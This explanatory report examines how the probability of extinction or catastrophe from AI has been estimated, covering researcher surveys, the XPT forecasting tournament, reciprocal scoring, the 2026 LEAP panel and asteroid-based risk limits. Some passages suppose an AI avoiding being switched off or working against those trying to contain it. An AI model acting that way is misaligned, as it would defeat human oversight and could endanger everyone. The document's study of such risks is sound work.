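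Her argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the public did give an answer of 5%. The same distortion may affect AI researchers, though probably less strongly. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of its next respondents the odds version, with its examples of rare events. If the bias exists, it inflates the published figures, possibly by a large factor.

Most respondents have also not studied the question for long. That makes their answers noisy, but it is less clear whether it makes them too high or too low. Those who had thought about the social impacts of very advanced AI "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Perhaps thinking about the risk makes people more worried, in which case answers given after little thought are too low. It is just as possible that worried people spend more time thinking about it. Grace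 uses the agreement between the two groups to show that enthusiasts didn't drive the result. But if people who can barely remember considering the subject give the same median as people who have their own views on it, specialist knowledge has little effect on the median.

The respondents' views on policy give another reason not to take each number literally. When asked in 2024 which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and 63% preferred the current pace or a faster one, the two groups must have overlapped considerably. Some of the people in both may believe that the benefits justify the risk, or that going faster is safer. Others may not have meant 10% as literally as they would when judging the risk of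 a flight they were about to board.

Grace calls the answers rough estimates and says there is little reason to think them highly reliable. She values them because people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey disproved it. The conclusion that some are worried is well supported, because it requires only that many researchers sincerely regard the risk as more than negligible, even if all of their numbers are wrong.

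### Who becomes an AI researcher

Even if every AI researcher responded, the sample would include only people who chose to work on AI. They are more likely than other scientists to believe that AI will become very powerful, which would push the estimates up because people who doubt this have little reason to fear AI. But people who think AI could kill everyone may avoid building it, and those who stay have careers and reputations that give them a reason to think it is safe. Both would push the estimates down. Nobody has measured the upward or downward effect, so we don't know whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

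The AI Impacts survey probably also includes too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies, Portfolio notes, have published less and less at the six venues. These researchers know more about unreleased systems than most academics do. It is unclear whether including more of them would raise the median. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave high figures in September 2026, but they chose to speak, and colleagues who stayed quiet may disagree. In 2023, the median was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents.

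### Other groups, other questions

Surveys of other groups have produced estimates from far below 10% to far above it. Four recent ones had different respondents and questions from the AI Impacts survey.

| Group | When | People | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | 59 | extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | median 25% |
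| Audience at a Harvard book talk | March 2026 | 89 | extinction or disempowerment from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | median 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
| Nordic researchers and experts | November 2026 | 50 | extinction or permanent loss of control from AI before 2050 | from low to 60–80%; some gave no figure |
| International AI experts | late 2025 | 272 | over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years, for each of 24 risks | at least 10% for 18 of the risks |

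The safety leaders were at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks. Their mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who already considered the danger serious enough to work on, so a high median was to be expected. The question did not mention AI, so the 25% median also covers nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might end or disempower humanity. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% and saw most of the danger in permanent disempowerment.

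*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after an event at Harvard. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens to kill everyone, then answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience for about 50 minutes. Before the talk, the median answer was already in the 40% to 60% range, roughly ten times the 2023 median among AI researchers for nearly the same question. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the gap shows how much self-selection can affect a survey's results.

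Kestin and Soares also asked a different question. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes their figure a conditional forecast. They had people choose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number, and five of the ranges were above 20%. Someone with only a vague idea of the risk may take the middle range, 40% to 60%, as a moderate answer.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it, using the midpoint of each range. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. An hour of discussion can shift newcomers' estimates, but they had just heard one side's leading advocate and some may have felt pressure to agree,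 so the shift is little evidence of whether the new estimates were better.

The Nordic poll, by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, asked about the risk up to 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes three groups. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak. A third group said that too little is known to make an estimate. Any median would leave out this last group. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey may have shared that view but given a number anyway, since 96% of those who saw a typical question answered it.

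In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would do by late 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks if practical safeguards were in place.

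These figures use a much lower threshold than the AI Impacts ones, though they look more alarming and cover only the next five years. A million deaths, or about one person in 8,300, would count as a catastrophe. So would a financial loss of $100 billion, even if nobody died, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that some may have focused on money because it is easy to quantify. An expert could give all 24 risks a high chance of catastrophe by this definition and still consider extinction practically impossible.

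### Asking the machines

In November 2026 Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, word for word. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings. At default settings, the models' median answer was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Loss of control was given as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

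Kauk considers it unlikely that the 241 models' answers are independent judgments, so they do not confirm the median of the 2024 survey as answers from 241 new experts would. Developers train language models on what people have written, including news reports of earlier surveys and of public figures who say 10%, and then train them further on how to answer. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The 2024 result cannot be the source of all the answers, because half of the models came out before March 2026 and AI Impacts did not publish it until September, but 10% was already a familiar figure in the debate.

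Agreement adds little evidence when the answers share a source. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, and all the models are equally accurate, the average of n models is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented value and may well be too low, 241 models are worth about two. If they all simply repeat the same published figure, they are worth one, and the person who first published it has already had a say.

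Some of the results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk says better models may know more about what AI can do, but notes that the data don't show this. But more reasoning barely changed the estimates, as one would expect if the models were recalling a number rather than working one out. Kauk suggests that a better test would be to train a model without published estimates and see whether it still gives a similar answer.

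## Running forecasting tournaments and panels

Researchers spend about 15 minutes on the AI Impacts survey and earn the same however carefully they answer. In a forecasting tournament, participants work for weeks or months, must explain their estimates to people who disagree, and compete for prizes. The largest tournament on human extinction, the XPT, ran from June to October 2022. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, also asked its LEAP panel in May and June 2026 to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

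### How the XPT worked

The XPT's 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she also reports answers on AI from 88 superforecasters. The two counts are almost certainly swapped, and the correct figures are 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

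Participants went through four stages, beginning with private forecasts. They later joined teams, where they read one another's reasons, argued, and could revise their numbers. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covered the results, participants could win prizes for persuading others with their arguments, accurately forecasting nearer events such as a small pandemic, and correctly guessing what other participants would say.

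The experts were not representative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that experts willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. That would push the experts' estimates up. The AI Impacts survey also has non-response problems, but it reached far more AI researchers and is a better guide to their views as a group.

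### Paying people to predict each other

For dates after 2030, the institute could not wait for the outcome before handing out prizes. It used reciprocal scoring, a method set out by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In its basic form it works like this:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and split them into two teams that cannot talk to each other.
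2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organisers work out each team's median.
4. Each forecaster receives a prize, which is smaller the greater the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median.

Suppose the question is the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the five members of Team B answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20%. Their median is 2%. On Team A, Maria answered 3% and Tom 10%. Maria is one percentage point away from Team B's median and Tom is eight, so their squared errors are 1 and 64, and Maria earns more. The organisers can pay both of them that week because the scores don't depend on whether extinction happens.

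Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers could encourage accuracy. Forecasters who can't talk to each other need some answer to converge on. If each expects the others to try to be accurate, the obvious choice is the most accurate answer they can find.

But they could converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. With no effort they would say zero. A quick web search might give them 100 million, and serious modelling 500 million. They win a prize only if all three agree. If Anna and Bob say zero, Charlie loses the prize by saying anything else, however good his model is. The same holds for 100 million and 500 million, so all three answers are stable.

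Two assumptions rule out the lazy answers. The first is that at least one forecaster always does the hard work, and the others know it. The second is that everyone who does the work expects the others to do it too and reach the same answer. If Anna is certain to do the work, Bob and Charlie can match her answer only by doing it too.

The assumption about effort is reasonable for people who have spent years building a reputation for forecasting. The assumption about reaching the same answer is much harder to believe for AI, because people who have studied the risk for years give answers from well under 1% to nearly 100%, and everyone in the field knows it. If Maria believes after months of study that the risk is 10%, but expects Team B's median to be 2%, she can expect the largest prize by answering 2%.

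How far she shades her answer depends on how much she cares about the truth for its own sake. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster who reports f gets a payoff of

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here θ is the best possible forecast, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best report is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say:

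f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

If Maria gives the truth and the prize equal weight, she reports 6%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her, she reports 2.8%. This conflict doesn't arise in the model, because each forecaster has one unbiased piece of evidence and so expects the others to agree with her on average. The assumption that the evidence is unbiased also matters, because if everyone has read the same misleading source, they will all make the same mistake and all collect the prize.

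The XPT avoided the shading problem by asking for two numbers on each long-range question. Hadshar explains that participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score graded only the second number, so Maria could have given 10% as her own view and 2% as her guess of the median without hurting her score. The XPT's figures for 2050 and 2100 are therefore considered opinions that participants had to defend in writing, but no prize depended directly on how well judged they were.

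### Testing the method

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in two studies, only one of which allowed a comparison with actual outcomes. In that study, run in June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the last day of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and new Covid-19 cases in India. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to come closest to the actual outcomes, and another by trying to come closest to the answers of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the prizes only by lottery.

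The researchers put the errors on a common scale on which lower is better. The median was −0.53 for the people rewarded for matching the outcomes, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which graded the full range that people gave and not just their central estimate, those rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than those rewarded for matching the outcomes (−0.51 compared with −0.61), but still much better than the control group (−0.32). So for these questions, rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked almost as well as rewarding them for matching the outcomes.

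These were easy conditions for the method. The forecasts ran for less than four weeks, and every question linked to historical data, so a participant could expect the panel to be looking at much the same evidence. The superforecasters were also the most accurate group, with a median of −0.87, so their answers were a good proxy for the truth. Nobody knows whether any panel's answers about extinction from AI are a good proxy.

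The other study, in the summer of 2020, was about policies against Covid-19. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records predicted how many Americans would die of the disease, first with no sudden change of policy and then under 13 alternatives, such as a federal mask mandate, a ban on large gatherings or a three-week stay-at-home order. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their predictions came to the other team's median. The researchers wanted a method that doesn't need an outcome because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt.

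The teams could not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would be an identical ranking). Some of the ranking also fits later research. The forecasters put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and a study of European regions later found that such bans did little. They put the stay-at-home order above every other single policy, but later evidence for that placement is weaker. These comparisons are only sanity checks, as Karger and colleagues call them, because the later studies looked at somewhat different policies in different places.

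However, two of the forecasts in that study could later be checked. Assuming no policy change, the median forecast was 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The official counts were just under 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The forecasters had given wide ranges, and the 2020 count fell near the upper quarter of theirs. But with three months of 2021 left, that year's count was already almost three times their central estimate. Agreement between two skilled teams suggests that they reasoned alike, but both can still be wrong.

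### When the median is already public

Forecasters who have to predict what the next panel will say about AI can take a shortcut by looking up the last panel's published median, just as Anna, Bob and Charlie could all settle on the 100 million from a web search. If enough people do this, the new median will match the old one and seem to confirm it. Karger and colleagues suggest ways to discourage laziness, such as making forecasters contribute visibly to discussions and having judges grade their reasoning. These measures would probably make people work harder, but forecasters would still remember any published figure they had read.

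Forecasters can also copy earlier estimates when there is no prize. The XPT's reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and people who are unsure of a number tend to stay near one they have just seen. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, close enough to 5% that it is reasonable to suspect copying. The superforecasters read the same list, but their median was 0.38%, so they did not simply adopt its figures. An organiser could measure the effect by hiding earlier estimates from a random half of the participants.

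### The forecasts

The table shows the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
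| Catastrophe from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. The 2030 ratio is probably the least meaningful, because it depends on whether people can tell one in a million from one in 5,000. Avital Morris, writing with the institute about lessons for future tournaments, notes that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until asked about them, and then to overestimate them. The institute was still looking for a better way to ask about such small probabilities.

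Both groups considered a catastrophe much more likely than extinction because, according to the team summaries, killing nearly everyone is hard. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. It added that uncontacted peoples, who don't depend on the rest of civilisation, number about ten thousand, twice the extinction threshold. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI wouldn't need to hunt anyone if, for its own purposes, it made the planet uninhabitable, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

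The superforecasters took that second possibility fairly seriously. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4%, but gave them only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe is a rough method, but it suggests they thought about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. AI also accounts for over a third of their 1% median for extinction from all causes.

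A group's median doesn't show how much its members disagreed. In the first stage, the superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 ranged from 0% to 21.9%, although the group's median ended at one in a million. Forecasters with similar track records thus ranged from being certain that AI wouldn't cause extinction by 2030 to seeing more than a one in five chance that everyone would die within eight years.

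The medians also depend on who happened to be counted. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters and about 21 of the AI experts answered a further survey. Hadshar reports that the median tournament forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.225% for these superforecasters and 2% for these experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. Leaving out ten superforecasters and eight experts lowered the medians by 41% and 33% without anyone changing their forecast, so the second digit in 0.38% is not very meaningful.

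That survey also asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% and the experts' was 6%. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and named no cause. The survey figures match the tournament's figures for extinction from all causes, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts in all fields. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate. That increase is real if participants took the survey question to be about AI, but it could also come from the survey question covering other causes of extinction.

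The two groups agreed more about what to do than about the risk. The institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among ways of reducing existential risk, and both gave AI the largest share. A forecaster can think, without contradiction, that a danger is unlikely and that too few people are working on it.

### Four months of argument

The organisers had expected discussion to bring the forecasts closer together, but it hardly did. Morris reports that on the questions where participants disagreed most, including extinction from AI by 2100, they were nearly as far apart at the end as at the beginning. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few forecasters, and most still held their earlier views, according to Astral Codex Ten.

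In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, their journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern fits their explanation, but someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would make similar forecasts.

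Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, gave more ordinary explanations in an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, though he met only a small share of the participants, and other teams may have had stronger experts. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

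Other participants described how the debate worked in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waited more than a week for most replies and by then had forgotten the details. Most of their dozen or so teammates used anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up calls, because they could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread. Elsewhere, a participant recalled colleagues who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

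A few people's complaints can't establish how good the debate was overall, and a handful of absurd answers hardly affects a median. But the complaints do weaken the conclusion that each side heard the other's best arguments and remained unpersuaded. In many teams, those arguments may never have come up, or nobody reading had the time to follow them. The Forecasting Research Institute later tried a closer format with 22 people who disagreed about the risk. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the two sides' forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20% and 0.12%.

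### Good guessers and low estimates

In both groups, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates themselves. The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The best-scoring experts, of whom there were only five, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

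Hadshar cautions that superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known their friends' views.

The scoring alone could also produce the link. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated everyone else's long-range forecasts. When the median is 0.38%, someone who believes the risk is 20% and expects others to give similar estimates will score badly, whether or not 20% is a sensible estimate. Guessing too low is penalized less because there is so little room below the median. If the score uses squared distance, as in the Covid-19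 study, a guess of 0.01% receives a penalty of 0.14, while a guess of 5% receives a penalty of 21.

A link between low risk estimates and accuracy on questions with known answers would be better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. For now, a good reciprocal score is a weak reason to trust one participant's estimate over another's.

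### The 2026 panel

The XPT's forecasts date from before ChatGPT. Wave 9 of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophic risk. The question had the same threshold as in the XPT, more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and AI had to be the direct cause. Panelists answered it separately for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and for one in which it is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

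| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. In their comments, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the damage would ever reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

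An expert with exactly these views would put the overall risk by 2100 between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely they think each kind of progress is, provided that their figure for moderate progress lies between the other two. The XPT's AI experts were more worried in 2022. Their median for the same outcome, without any assumption about progress, was 12%, which is higher than the LEAP experts' figure even for the rapid scenario. The most likely explanation for the lower LEAP figures, despite four years of advances in AI, is that different people answered, and that the XPT's experts, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, were unusually worried to begin with. The choice of experts can apparently affect the estimate more than several years of advances in AI.

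Superforecasters doubted in the XPT that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, but in LEAP they gave a much smaller disaster a higher probability than experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The experts' median by 2100 was 15% with rapid progress. To find how much of the risk people attribute to AI, the institute divided each respondent's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. These shares are consistent with other causes adding about five percentage points in both scenarios, since 10 out of 15 is 67% and 2 out of 7 is 29%. Some respondents objected that the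 split is artificial. If an engineered pandemic began with advice from a chatbot, one forecaster might blame AI and another biology, so their shares would differ even if they agreed on what would happen.

The LEAP figures are probabilities of catastrophe, not extinction. A disaster that just met the threshold today would kill about 830 million people and leave almost 7.5 billion alive. The XPT's AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of their 12% for catastrophe, and the superforecasters put it at less than a fifth of their own catastrophe figure. If the experts' ratio held for the LEAP panel, 2% and 10% would become 0.5% and 2.5%, but the panelists did not give that ratio and may disagree with it. The probability of existential catastrophe could also be higher than the LEAP figures, because people could permanently lose control of their future to AI without a tenth of them dying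 in any five-year period.

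## Estimating from past frequencies and from a chain of steps

Tournament participants had to explain their forecasts but did not have to show a calculation. Two other methods produce an estimate by calculation. An analyst can count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car crashes, or can split an event into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. Counting gives useful limits on the risk from natural threats such as asteroids, while the best-known calculation for AI uses steps.

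### Extending a curve from small events to large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* how astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts on Earth, even though nobody has ever recorded one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and larger ones are rarer in a regular way, so they can plot frequency against size and extend the curve to sizes nobody has seen. They also need to know how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics show how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies for a long time and ruin agriculture worldwide.

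Such a curve often has the form

frequency = C × size^(−b)

where C and b are constants chosen to fit the data. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, list an impact by an asteroid at least 1 km across about every 500,000 years, and by one at least 5 km across every six million years. Five times the width makes an impact twelve times as rare, so b is about 1.5. Extended to 10 km, this curve predicts an impact every 17 million years or so. But the last known impact of that size, which formed the Chicxulub crater, happened 66 million years ago, so the curve probably makes such impacts look too common. Astronomers fit their curves to far more than two points, but any curve can go wrong once it leaves the data behind.

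For the near future, astronomers can estimate the risk more accurately than a long-run average allows. One impact in 500,000 years is a risk of about 1 in 5,000 per century, but astronomers have now found and tracked 95% of the asteroids larger than 1 km. If none of those is going to hit us, the risk comes only from the other 5% and falls to roughly 1 in 100,000. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) gives a similar figure of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord. The risk of extinction is lower still, because most impacts of that size would leave survivors, and some scholars think that part of humanity would survive even another Chicxulub.

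The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries the same method on terrorism. Researchers had compiled data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a similar curve. Extending the curve to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of three in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The death tolls of the recorded attacks span about three powers of ten, and extinction is about seven powers of ten beyond that. The curve's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven powers of ten, that difference would change the estimate by a factor of more than ten billion.

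The frequency of small asteroid impacts can help estimate the frequency of large ones because both follow the same physics. Extrapolating this way is less reliable for terrorism, since a group able to kill everyone would need quite different weapons from a group that bombs a train. It is even less reliable for AI, which has caused too few deaths for anyone to fit a curve. A curve fitted to today's systems also would not apply to the far more capable ones that people fear.

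### What humanity's survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put a limit on all natural risks at once, including any that nobody has thought of. They start from the fact that humanity is still here. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. The researchers then ask what rate would have made survival for that long a one-in-a-million fluke:

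e^(−200,000μ) = 1/1,000,000

μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 per year

They are therefore almost certain that the natural risk is lower than this. If they rule out every rate that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, the limit is stricter but less certain. The limit is also stricter if they date humanity's origin earlier.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk that gives a 1-in-10 chance of surviving | Annual risk that gives a 1-in-a-million chance |
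|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, these limits run from about 0.7% down to about 0.01%.

This calculation may underestimate the risk, because any species that checks its own record will find that it has survived, however dangerous its past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this matters by adding a second chance event, the development of science. In their simplest model, a species has the same small chance of developing science every year. Correcting for survival then raises the limits by less than a factor of two, even if science would normally take billions of years to appear.

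The effect is small because a species with a dangerous past would have a short history. Suppose species like ours typically lasted 1,000 years. The few that developed science would have done so very early and would look back on about 1,000 years of history, whereas we look back on 200,000.

The calculation fails only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every species with science would have survived at least that long, whatever the risk. The researchers find a fixed time implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing of such developments seems to depend partly on chance.

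Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on our own survival. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for each species. That fits the limits based on *Homo sapiens* alone but is somewhat higher than the 1 in 870,000 based on the whole genus, which is a reason not to rely on the strictest figure. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that early humans' survival may be a poor guide to how modern civilisation, with its own weaknesses, would cope with the same natural threats.

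The calculation puts no upper limit on the risk from AI, because it covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. The record for a new technology is too short to rule out much. By the one-in-ten standard, 81 years with nuclear weapons rule out only an extinction risk above about 2.8% per year. The four years since the release of ChatGPT rule out only a risk above 44% per year from systems of that kind, and there is no record for superintelligence.

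### Which past cases resemble AI?

To estimate a probability from past frequencies, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class. They note that people have tried extinctions of animal species, global transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. In their view, we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

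Estimates based on animal extinctions vary enormously depending on which extinctions a forecaster counts. At the highest rate for mammals, humanity's risk would be about 0.02% per century. But our ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction, and a forecaster who counted only species that met a more intelligent competitor would get a much higher figure. One problem with that comparison, as Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of how they build AI.

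Industrial transformations have the opposite problem, since there are hardly any to count. Humanity survived the spread of farming and the industrial revolution. But if every such transformation had a 30% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still survive two of them about half the time.

People's biggest worry about AI is that a system with its own goals might actively work against those trying to contain it. Accidents are plentiful, but the records of plane crashes and reactor meltdowns used to calculate their frequency include no cases like that. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

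Philip Tetlock is more hopeful about forecasting events that look unique. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he notes that a forecaster could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. He defends the same approach for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far more unusual than any of these, though they accept that the difference is one of degree. They suggest that for car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

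Their argument is strong against using a single frequency for the whole event, since the candidate frequencies give such different answers, but weaker against using frequencies for parts of it. People have often had to respond to disasters that could have been worse, and AI might cause one that serves as a warning. But forecasters choose different precedents here too. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expects the world to waste any warning, because Covid-19 did trillions of dollars of damage and governments still had not stopped risky research on viruses. Carlsmith replies that much smaller nuclear disasters, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, provoked a strong reaction. Tetlock's method gives both a starting point but no way to choose between these precedents.

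### Carlsmith's six steps

When there are no cases to count, researchers often multiply guessed probabilities. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do this to argue that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If such a war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious upper limit on natural risk.

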